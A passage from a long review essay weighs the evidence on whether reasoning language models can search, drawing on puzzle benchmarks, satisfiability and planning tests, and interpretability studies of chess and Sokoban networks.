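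The mistakes were often trivial. o4-mini would choose the right move but leave out one red checker from a long row when it copied out the new position. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Language models are known to miscount when they copy long runs of the same symbol, and the puzzle has many such runs. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini's errors came mostly from choosing the wrong move, even though the prompt contained the strategy.

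These trouble spots make accuracy rise and fall as the puzzle grows. With one call per move and voting, GPT-5.2 solved 20 per cent of the puzzles with 13 checkers a side, all of those with 14, none with 15 and 96 per cent with 16. Someone who saw only the results for 14 and 15 would report a collapse. Shojaee and colleagues took earlier failure on larger puzzles as a sign of inconsistent reasoning, but GPT-5.2 did worse on a smaller puzzle than on a larger one because it miscounted a row of checkers. Such miscounting doesn't directly explain the Tower of Hanoi result, since o4-mini's errors there were spread fairly evenly over the moves.

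A system that sees only one position at a time cannot recover from such a mistake, because the wrong position becomes the starting point for everything after it. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. Their method, LEAD, keeps the single-move calls but adds a second stage when the votes disagree. In that stage, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and the system counts which move these longer attempts give at the disputed step. An attempt that starts from the earlier position counts only if it includes the move already made.

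With 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when the call began at that move, 74 per cent of the time when it began one move earlier, and every time when it began two moves earlier. The model was plainly able to work out the right move. With LEAD, it solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers a side and 80 per cent of those with 17, which take 323 moves. o4-mini with LEAD solved 76 per cent of puzzles with 13 a side, compared with none using voting alone.

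### How a model's own mistakes affect it

The text a model has already written can help or harm it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied the harm with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, it receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Almost all the models managed the first step. But when they had to answer directly, without written reasoning, even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns.

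The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the team edited the conversation history to include a chosen share of wrong totals. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when every earlier total was correct, so length alone reduces accuracy. More mistakes in the history reduced it further. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue error-ridden text with more errors. Larger models were no less prone to it.

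Self-conditioning, where a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, is a poor fit for Apple's study, though Sinha and colleagues present it as part of the answer to that study. They found that recent reasoning models are not affected by their earlier mistakes, and Apple's main result is about reasoning models. Apple's scoring also stops at the first illegal move, so no earlier illegal move could have caused the failure. Self-conditioning could still matter if the earlier mistakes were in the written reasoning, or were legal moves that led the wrong way.

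Their general argument is more persuasive. They argue that the models in Apple's study must have known the right plan, because they at first followed it for many moves. This holds for the Tower of Hanoi, where the same models can also write a program that solves the puzzle. It does not hold for River Crossing, where Claude went wrong around the fourth crossing and gave little sign of having a workable plan.

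They also show that small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. If a model has the same accuracy p at every step, it has a 50 per cent chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error. Raising p from 99 to 99.9 per cent would hardly change the score on an ordinary test, but it increases that number from 69 steps to 693.

### What the supplied procedures tested

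Apple's experiment of giving models the solution algorithm in the prompt seems like the best way to tell whether they fail to find the solution or fail to carry it out. If they had failed only because they couldn't find it, they should have succeeded once they were given the algorithm. They still failed, which for the Tower of Hanoi supports the view that the problem was carrying it out.

Critics objected that the models already knew the Tower of Hanoi procedure, so supplying it could not have helped. Shojaee and colleagues replied by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. Supplying the procedure again made no real difference, and they took this as evidence of a general weakness in following logical steps.

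The two procedures have little in common, however. The Tower of Hanoi procedure is recursive and produces exactly one move per call. It never has to take back a move, although a model following it has to remember which nested call it is in. The Checker Jumping procedure is a backtracking search. It goes along the board from left to right, tries moving each checker one square forward and then two, and leaves the model to backtrack when it gets stuck.

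For example, with two checkers on each side, the solution takes eight moves and passes through nine positions, counting the start. But a solver who follows Apple's procedure by hand visits 15 positions, including six on dead ends. Larger boards have more and longer dead ends.

The pseudocode is also incomplete. It uses an undefined function, TryMove, and contains no recursive call, although the prompt describes it as recursive. It also ends by reporting that there is no solution, whatever the attempted moves led to. A note to use backtracking appears underneath. A model has to work out what the procedure was meant to do and fill in the missing steps, so the experiment can't support the conclusion that the models fail "even when given explicit algorithm steps".

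Pushkin and Abbé put a proper recipe for Checker Jumping in their prompts. It lists a few local patterns that make a position unwinnable, such as two red checkers next to each other just to the right of the gap when neither has reached its final place. At each turn, the solver makes any legal move that doesn't create one of these patterns, and never has to undo a move. Giving this recipe to the models in Apple's study would have been a fairer test of whether they could carry out instructions for an unfamiliar puzzle. If they had then solved puzzles with well over four checkers a side, that would have shown that their trouble was in finding the moves.

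### How far newer models get

Most of these measurements come from models released in 2025. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and to later models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. Its title suggests that such limits remain, but it is not settled how many more disks the best models of 2026 can handle than those in Apple's study.

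Other tasks allow a rough estimate. On the shuffled Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli's fitted accuracy curves fall to 50 per cent at about 37 moves for R1, 69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 130 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pro therefore lasts three and a half times as long as R1, but the additional moves are enough for fewer than two extra disks. On Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, R1 completed a little over 100 steps in one go, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

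Keeping a running total is simpler than tracking ten disks on three pegs, so the step counts may not carry over to the Tower of Hanoi. If the ratio between the two models' counts did carry over, GPT-5 would make about 20 times as many moves as R1 before failing, and would collapse at around 13 disks instead of nine. At 13 disks, the list of moves alone takes more than the 64,000 tokens that Apple allowed. GPT-5 would then reach the output limit at about the same puzzle size at which it began to make mistakes, and the Tower of Hanoi could no longer be used to distinguish the two causes of failure.

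## Whether models can solve puzzles that require search

A fair test of search needs a puzzle with no known recipe for the moves. The answer should be short, so that a model that finds it will probably also write it out correctly. The difficulty should come from the number of options a solver has to reject, and the tester should be able to raise that number without making the answer much longer. The model should also not have seen the puzzle or its solution in training.

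The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of search. A rule found in many textbooks gives every move, so solving the puzzle doesn't require search. The solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk, so large puzzles also test whether a model can write out a long answer.

River Crossing with three pairs and a boat for two comes much closer to testing search, since the answer is short and there are few legal moves at each crossing. For example, of the ten ways to fill the boat for the sixth crossing, seven break the rule, one undoes the fifth crossing, and the other two are the same move with the names swapped. The puzzle's main weakness as a test is that its solution is on Wikipedia.

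A model that searches with limited room to work should do gradually worse as puzzles require more search, while a model that relies on stored routines should do badly once a puzzle is presented differently. Renaming the pieces will also hurt a model that searches, because names give hints. For example, a solver who reads "truck" will guess that it moves packages. The two kinds of model therefore have to be told apart by how much worse they do after the renaming.

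### Games without instructions

The most recent results come from a set of small interactive games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a player has to learn how each game works and what its goal is before carrying out a strategy. The set has 135 games, some of them private, according to ddxgz's personal blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

The score for each level is the number of actions in a human baseline divided by the number the model takes, squared. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25 per cent. Only actions in the game count, so a model that works out the effect of a move in its reasoning scores higher than one that makes the move to see what happens. The test therefore rewards search that a model does before acting.

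The ARC Prize foundation released the test in March 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent a few weeks after those models came out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent later in the year, up from a previous record of 7.8 per cent. By November, the best models had reached the test's ceiling. The table shows some of the results that ARC Prize listed in autumn 2026, next to scores on ARC-AGI-2, an older test in which a model infers a pattern from a few example grids.

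| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |

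These scores are evidence against the idea that the best models can only replay routines, because the games were designed to be new and the player isn't given rules to match against those of known games. This evidence doesn't extend to the smaller models. Inkling 2 Small solves four in five of the grid puzzles but almost none of the games, so what it learned for the grid puzzles did not carry over to the games.

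Memory also makes a large difference. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the 2026 model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could keep only the notes it chose to carry forward, and 99.9 per cent with a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Losing earlier reasoning can evidently reduce a model's score by a third, so some of the low scores from earlier in the year may also reflect poor memory.

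The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts such settings if every customer can use them and no one developed them for the test. Systems built for the games are listed separately. One of these, Tycho, scored 100 per cent on the public games in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho's language model can have a second component write a program that simulates the game, then use that program to plan.

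The games have two drawbacks as evidence about search. Developers have been able to study the public ones since March, and the rise in scores from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent within the year may be partly due to training on similar games. The published scores also don't show how performance changes as a level requires more searching, which is better tested with logic problems.

### Logical satisfiability

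In a satisfiability problem, the solver gets a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". It must find true-or-false values for the variables that make every clause hold, or report that none exist. When each clause has three parts, as here, the problem is called 3-SAT, and no known method solves every case efficiently.

Random 3-SAT formulas come close to meeting all four conditions. The answer is one value per variable. A program can generate as many new formulas as the tester wants. And the tester can change the amount of search while keeping the number of variables fixed, by changing the number of clauses. Each clause rules out an eighth of all assignments, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has on average

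2^n × (7/8)^m

solutions. With ten variables and 20 clauses, that is about 71 of the 1,024 possible assignments. With 43 clauses, it is about three. Formulas with few clauses are easy because many assignments work, and formulas with very many clauses are easy because contradictions turn up quickly. The hardest ones lie in between, at about 4.27 clauses per variable, where half of all large random formulas have a solution. Ordinary solving programs have to backtrack most there.

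In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) questions whether language models find the same formulas hard as solvers do. He built two kinds of unsolvable formula with nearly the same number of clauses per variable. A standard solver hit up to 51 times as many dead ends on one kind as on the other. If the models searched as the solver does, they should have done better on the kind with fewer dead ends. In July 2026, Verma reported that Llama 3.3 did 20 percentage points better on that kind and Mistral Large 3 did 17 points better, but Llama 4 Maverick did 32 points worse. On average, the three models did less than two points better on it.

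Verma then took formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no sharing, which is impossible. Llama 3.3 correctly classified all of them as unsolvable in the standard wording. When Verma renumbered the variables and shuffled the clauses, which doesn't change the logic, it was right only 6.7 per cent of the time, as one would expect from a stored routine. Llama 4 got nearly all of them wrong in both versions.

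But none of these three is a reasoning model. The one reasoning model in the main comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gave no verdict on 189 of 243 formulas, and Verma left it out. His two kinds of formula also have a shortcut that the solver can't easily use. Each describes a network in which every junction requires an odd or even number of its links to be "on", and the requirements add up to an odd number. But each "on" link is counted at two junctions, so the total has to be even. A model that uses this fact can reject both kinds of formula without searching.

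The results are different for reasoning models. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, found that most models call nearly every formula satisfiable, which can earn a high score if most of the formulas are. They therefore tested models on pairs, each made up of an unsatisfiable formula and a version made satisfiable by changing one literal or deleting one clause. A model got credit only if it judged both formulas correctly, so always answering "satisfiable" scores zero and random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

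The test used 70 pairs of formulas at each size. The 2025 model GPT-5, without tools, was right about both formulas in 79 per cent of pairs with 25 variables. Each of these formulas has 33.5 million possible assignments, too many for the model to have tried them all, so it must have had some way of ruling out many at a time or of recognising contradictions. Most models without reasoning training scored below 20 per cent at that size.

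With 50 variables, GPT-5's score fell to 35 per cent, but only about a fifth of its runs finished within the time limit. Since 35 per cent is more than a fifth, the score must cover only the finished runs, and GPT-5 can have solved at most about 7 per cent of all the pairs. The decline is consistent with a model that can search but runs out of time. Zhang and colleagues also tested clauses with two parts instead of three, which can be solved by an efficient method, and GPT-5 still did very well with 50 variables. The number of variables alone therefore doesn't explain the decline, although two-part formulas can be contradictory with fewer clauses, and the shorter text may have helped.

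The team also rewrote the formulas as problems about covering the links of a network and about packing boxes. For most models, the verdicts on the original and rewritten versions agreed more than 80 per cent of the time. This agreement is strong evidence against stored routines only when a model is usually right, as GPT-5 was on small formulas, because a model that always answers "satisfiable" will give matching verdicts every time.

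A model can get a deceptively high score on yes-or-no questions by answering "satisfiable" too often. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) therefore requires the seven public reasoning models it tests to give the satisfying assignment itself. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, using about 5,000 random formulas of up to ten variables. They presented many of the formulas as menus, with each clause written as a diner's likes and dislikes.

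In a study published in April 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 all did well at finding assignments that satisfy easy Boolean formulas, but their accuracy fell to about 10 per cent on hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 did better on the hard formulas than the others did on the easy ones. Its accuracy also hardly depended on what share of the possible assignments were solutions. One would expect this from systematic search, which will find even a single solution, rather than from guessing, which succeeds less often as solutions become rarer.

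R1 still failed often in the hard region, partly because it stopped before trying every assignment, even though there were at most 1,024. It also wrote more on the harder formulas. Familiarity, which Palod and colleagues used to explain the length of their maze logs, does not easily explain this, because a random formula with 43 clauses looks much like one with 30.

R1 is also one of the models that collapsed in Apple's study. It could not find 11 legal crossings in River Crossing, but two months earlier it had searched with some success on another problem, so it did not lack search altogether.

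### Sudoku and other constraint puzzles

Pencil puzzles such as Sudoku resemble satisfiability problems because the solver must fill a grid without breaking any rules. *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, published in March 2026, uses 300 pencil puzzles of 20 varieties. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and solutions seldom appear online because the community that shares the puzzles considers it bad manners to post solutions.

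GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that lets users choose how much it reasons, did better with every increase in effort.

| Reasoning effort | One go, 300 puzzles | With a board that reports broken rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 0% |
| Low | 2.3% | 10.0% |
| Medium | 9.3% | 23.3% |
| High | 20.7% | 36.7% |
| Extra high | 27.0% | 56.0% |

The second column of scores comes from 30 puzzles, except for the last figure, which comes from 84. GPT-5.2 solved 20.2 per cent of those 84 in one go. The first column understates what the model could do at the highest setting, because 35 per cent of requests at that setting ended in an error after one to four hours. About 42 per cent of the answers it did return were correct.

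We would expect a model that searches to improve steadily as it gets more time. A model that relies on stored routines might also benefit from some extra writing, but it is less clear why it would keep improving after an hour.

The number of moves in a solution explained only 9 per cent of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle. How repetitive the solution was, measured by how far a compression program could shrink it, explained 39 per cent. Models did better when the moves followed a pattern, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble ferrying 100 pairs across a river in a boat for four. We would expect this whether models search or follow a routine, because a repetitive solution is easier to produce by routine and also requires fewer decisions in a search.

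The best model solved only five of the 15 Sudokus, although Sudoku is surely the kind of puzzle that models have read most about. It solved all 15 puzzles of a much more obscure kind called norinori, in which the solver shades pairs of adjacent cells. The samples are tiny and norinori has simpler rules, but a model that depended mainly on stored solutions would probably do better on Sudoku.

Extra rules can also make Sudoku unfamiliar. *Sudoku-Bench* (2025) collects 100 such variants, many with rules invented for a single puzzle. The puzzles were chosen to require a "break-in", a first insight specific to that grid, so that a solver can't get started with the standard techniques. They range from 4 × 4 grids to 9 × 9 grids that only the best human solvers can finish.

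*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to write new problems for every test and check their solutions. The program draws each problem from more than 10^15 possibilities and limits its size so that the answer fits within a model's output limit, which addresses one of the main complaints about Apple's study. On the hardest of the three sets of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.21 per cent. Two older models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 33.37 and 27.16 per cent.

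Srivastava and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls sharply between problems with efficient methods and problems that need exponential search. Their hard set includes logic grids, graph colouring and satisfiability problems, but also the Tower of Hanoi and a matrix problem that a standard procedure solves without search. The satisfiability problems have at most eight variables, and so at most 256 assignments to try. A low average on this set could therefore come from several different weaknesses.

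Without tools, accuracy across all tasks, including easy ones, fell by 16.81 per cent for GPT-5, 15.86 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 43.95 per cent for GPT-5-nano. The smallest model depended on tools the most, perhaps because it makes more mistakes when it has to carry out the steps itself.

### When written reasoning gets in the way

Writing out a search as text makes a model's output longer, and each added line can contain an error. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, tested when these drawbacks outweigh the benefit. They generated more than 23 million statements in formal logic, each with a proof that it is true or false. They trained one set of models to write the proof before the verdict and another set to give the verdict immediately. They trained both sets on statements with short proofs, then tested them on statements with longer ones.

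A program produced the proofs by trying rules in a fixed order and backing up whenever it got stuck, and some of the dead ends remain in the text. So the models that wrote proofs were learning to search by writing out the steps.

The title refers to the shape of the problems. A family of problems is broad, like a round loaf, if it contains many different statements of a given size, and deep, like a baguette, if each statement takes many steps to settle. Models that wrote proofs did better than models that answered immediately on the broad, shallow families, but worse on the narrow, deep ones, by as much as 50 percentage points for a model with seven billion parameters. That gap was on a version of the pigeon problem, whose proofs can grow exponentially.

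Many of the failures on deep problems were proofs that never ended. The models that wrote proofs generally made fewer ordinary errors, such as calling a false statement true. So they struggled less with judging the statements than with finishing a long search without losing track of it.

Tong and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a much simpler task, where they could work out why it occurs. The task has B separate chains (the breadth) of D symbols each (the depth), and a small network must decide whether one symbol leads to another. They measured how large a task the network could learn as they increased its width H, the number of values it uses to represent each symbol.

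| | Greatest depth | Greatest breadth | Accuracy on longer distances as breadth grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | proportional to H | proportional to H² | falls as 1/B² |
| Written steps | proportional to √H | proportional to H² | stays level |

Quadrupling the network's width quadruples the depth it can handle when it answers immediately, but only doubles the depth it can handle when it writes out the steps. This is because the relevant symbol is one of D symbols in the text, and its signal weakens as the list grows. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary of the work for a wider audience, describes long reasoning as diluting the information needed for the answer. Raju and Netrapalli explain errors in the Tower of Hanoi similarly.

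The experiment is limited because its models imitated proofs from a program, whereas reasoning models learn through reinforcement what to write and when to stop. The answers were also only true or false, so a model that replied immediately could sometimes be right because of a superficial cue. Still, the results show how a model can learn a search procedure, use it well on short problems, and collapse on long ones, so a collapse of that kind would not be evidence that the model had never learned to search.

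### Planning with the names changed

Kambhampati's group made renaming a standard test of whether models plan or retrieve. In the disguised version of a planning problem, random strings replace the names of all objects and actions. This doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which doesn't use the meanings of the words. In studies from 2023 and 2024, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues found that models had trouble even with short plans, and some early models solved no disguised problems.

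Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, repeated the comparison on much harder problems and later added newer models. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. Their block-stacking problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in an earlier standard set. Each model had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and a program checked every plan. The planning programs had 30 minutes per problem on one processor.

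The last two columns of the table give combined totals for two of the domains, Sokoban and Floortile. In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them. In Floortile, robots paint a floor and cannot cross the tiles they have painted. A bad move in either can make the goal unreachable, so a solver has to look ahead.

| Solver | All domains, ordinary names (of 360) | All domains, random names | Sokoban and Floortile, ordinary names (of 90) | Sokoban and Floortile, random names |
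|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 | 40 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 233 | 203 | 40 | 24 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 205 | 152 | 25 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 161 | 142 | 15 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 157 | 93 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 | 43 | 43 |

With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks. The totals somewhat overstate the models' ability to search, because problems in several of the domains can be solved by following a recipe. In the block-stacking problems, a solver can put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up, and Gemini often did this. In another domain, an elevator can collect and deliver the passengers one at a time. GPT-5 wrote a correct plan of 1,729 steps for one of these elevator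 problems, which is impressive execution but may not have involved any search.

The effect of renaming shrank with newer models. R1 lost 41 per cent of the problems it had solved, GPT-5 lost 26 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote far more reasoning on the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. A model that searches should write more when the names no longer help it rule out options, because it has more options to examine.

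Recognising the disguised domains doesn't seem to explain Gemini's success. Its reasoning showed that it regularly recognised four of the eight from their structure, including Sokoban and Floortile, and never recognised the other four. With the disguise, the number of problems it solved fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

The sceptics' best evidence about older models comes from Sokoban and Floortile. R1 solved 15 of these problems when they used ordinary names and none when the names were random, so most of its apparent planning on them must have depended on the words. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40 with ordinary names and 32 with random ones. It did identify the games, which would have suggested heuristics to try, but no set procedure solves a new Sokoban level, so the solver still has to find a sequence of pushes that leaves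 no box stuck.

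## Signs of search in the written reasoning and inside the network

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on disguised Sokoban levels are hard to explain without search, but a large enough stock of routines could explain any score. Several teams have therefore looked for search directly, either in a model's written reasoning or in its activations, the numbers the network computes internally.

### Wandering through the options

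Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, treat written reasoning as a path through a problem's states. They define the search as systematic if every step is legal, the path reaches a solution, and each state on it helps either to find a solution or to rule out an alternative.

"Reasoning LLMs Are Wandering Solution Explorers" describes eight ways in which models fail at search. Models step outside the problem, skip parts of it, or backtrack to the wrong place. They revisit old states or get stuck in a loop. They also work from outdated positions, miscalculate, and give answers that contradict their own reasoning. One test asked for an expression equal to 24 using 12, 13, 2 and 8, such as 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which it had already calculated as 19, before it found an answer. QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning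 model, alternated between two failed ideas until it ran out of tokens.

Lu and colleagues also argue that careless search gets exponentially worse as problems deepen. Imagine a tree of yes-or-no decisions that is d levels deep and has m solutions among its end points. At each fork, the solver keeps the branch that leads to a given solution with probability q and otherwise overlooks it. Its chance of finding at least one solution is

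1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

The table gives this chance for a solver that overlooks one such branch in ten (q = 0.9).

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 40 | 1.6% | 15% |

With ten solutions, the solver looks almost perfect down to depth ten, so a test made up of shallow problems would not reveal the fault. (The formula is rough, because it treats the ten solutions as independent, and one overlooked branch can hide several of them.)

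This is a plausible account of a collapse, but it doesn't show that the models have no general search, because a solver that overlooks one branch in ten is still searching. The comparison with a systematic solver also assumes almost no limit on how much the solver can write. A tree of depth 20 has about two million nodes, far more than a model can write out in 64,000 tokens. Any solver with that limit has to skip most branches, and how well it does depends on whether its heuristics skip the right ones. Lu and colleagues' definition ignores this limit because it requires a systematic path to reach a solution. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through an orderly search therefore counts as a wanderer.

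Their main measurement has a similar weakness. They asked six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. All six found a smaller share of the orderings as the total grew. But every ordering counts as a solution, and a standard procedure produces them all in turn, so the task tests execution more than search. The eight kinds of fault are better evidence because they show that these models searched badly in several tasks.

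### Going round in circles

A searcher that backs out of a dead end has to remember not to go down it again. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied models that fail to do this and repeat themselves until they reach their length limit. The researchers built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, including the Tower of Hanoi, path planning, logical paradoxes and long division. The model repeats a string of digits in a numerical loop and sentences in a statement loop, typically ones that express doubt about its last idea and start another attempt.

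Statement loops are more relevant to search, and they occur mostly in reasoning models. They affected 45 per cent of answers from a seven-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, but under 3 per cent of answers from each open-weight model without reasoning training. The loops usually began when the model could neither solve the problem nor stop. It first repeated the same ideas in different words, then repeated sentences word for word. Once the recent text was repetitive, the loop continued because the model attended mostly to the start of the text and the latest tokens.

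Reasoning training can teach a model to write "wait" and try again without teaching it to keep track of what it has already tried. But this fault is much rarer in stronger models. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, fell into statement loops in only 0.29 per cent of answers when they reasoned at length. Some of the problems also have no solution. A model should stop trying to resolve a paradox, but failing to stop is little evidence of whether it can find solutions that exist.

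### Switching backtracking on and off

All this evidence comes from the model's written reasoning, and Kambhampati's group argues that this text doesn't necessarily show how the model reached its answer. So a model could write "let me try something else" without doing it, and it could also search without mentioning it in the text.

Researchers can get around this objection by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted models' written reasoning in seven ways. The models usually recovered, and expressions of doubt helped them recover. When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning, these expressions tended to disappear and the models did worse. At least some expressions of doubt therefore affect the result.

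Other researchers have changed a model's activations as it writes. They average the activations just before a model backtracks, subtract the average over other text, and add the resulting pattern to the activations. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, took such a pattern from Llama 3.1 8B, a model without reasoning training. Adding it to a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason made that version backtrack more, but adding it to the original Llama did not. Reasoning training seems to have connected a pattern the original model already had to a new behaviour. The pattern is only part of the mechanism, since it also appeared where the model did not backtrack. The team also measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait", which doesn't show whether the model returned to an earlier option.

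Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found an internal pattern that tracks a model's stated confidence in an answer (*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*). When they strengthened it midway through the reasoning in three models with 32 billion parameters, the models proposed about four fewer answers and used 1,300 fewer tokens. When they weakened it, the models proposed nearly five more answers and used 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy hardly changed.

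That last result counts against reading every "wait" as a step in a search. In 84 to 89 per cent of runs, depending on the model, the model proposed only one distinct answer, and it proposed that answer five to nine times on average. Most of this backtracking was rechecking. But Cheng and colleagues looked only at what happens after a complete answer, and much of the backtracking in a search happens before there is one. Their tests were also mostly exam-style questions, which may require little search.

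The confidence patterns were very similar across five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, which suggests that one signal helps control rechecking in many subjects. A general search ability would need something like this signal, but deciding when to stop checking is only one part of search.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Looking for search is easier in a network that plays a game, because researchers know what a plan in the game looks like. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a conventional search. The paper tests the network without that search, so the network looks at a position once and picks a move.

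The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In each, the network has to find a winning move, and the best line continues with the opponent's reply and a second move by the network. They reasoned that if the network looks ahead, it should store information about its second move on the square where the moved piece will land. To test this, they replaced the activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the landing square of the second move cut the probability of the right first move, for example from 50 to 13 per cent. Replacing the activations on most other squares had far less effect. A simple classifier could also read the second move's landing square from the network's activations with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent from those of an untrained network.

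Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they followed only one line of play and did not show that the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the network does consider alternative lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead.

This is good evidence of search in one domain, but some of the machinery could not work in any other. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 components of the network that follow the moves of a particular chess piece, such as the knight, and these could not be used to solve a river-crossing puzzle.

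The same network also shows why a wrong answer is weak evidence that a system did not search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, and in 97 per cent of them the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the one it chose. The later layers favoured safe moves, and many of the right moves were sacrifices. When the team adjusted the activations to weaken that bias, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

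The collapse shows that reasoning models lack general search only if a model that searched would have given a solution. Yet the chess network Leela can find a checkmate and then play a different move. No one has shown that a reasoning model similarly finds a solution to one of Apple's puzzles and then gives a different answer, but the puzzle scores could not reveal it if one did.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

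*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of search. The network in the paper learned Sokoban by trial and error, with no built-in planning program or explicit model of the game. It performs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

The team trained simple classifiers to detect, for each square of the board, whether the network's plan included pushing a box off it and in which direction. Together, the classifiers' outputs formed routes from boxes to targets. The network built several routes at once, extending them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a short route turned out to be blocked, it switched to a longer one. Its plans also improved when the team made it stand still for five turns before moving.

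To check that the plans controlled the network's behaviour, the team built 200 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. They then altered the network's activations to favour the long route. The network followed the altered plan for its own path in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, and for the box's path in 56 to 81 per cent, depending on the layer. Random alterations of similar strength worked much less often.

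*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a network of this type. An obstacle produces negative values, which travel back along the planned route and erase its last few steps so another route can replace it. The network generates options, checks them against the walls and backtracks from those that fail, which is search by any reasonable definition.

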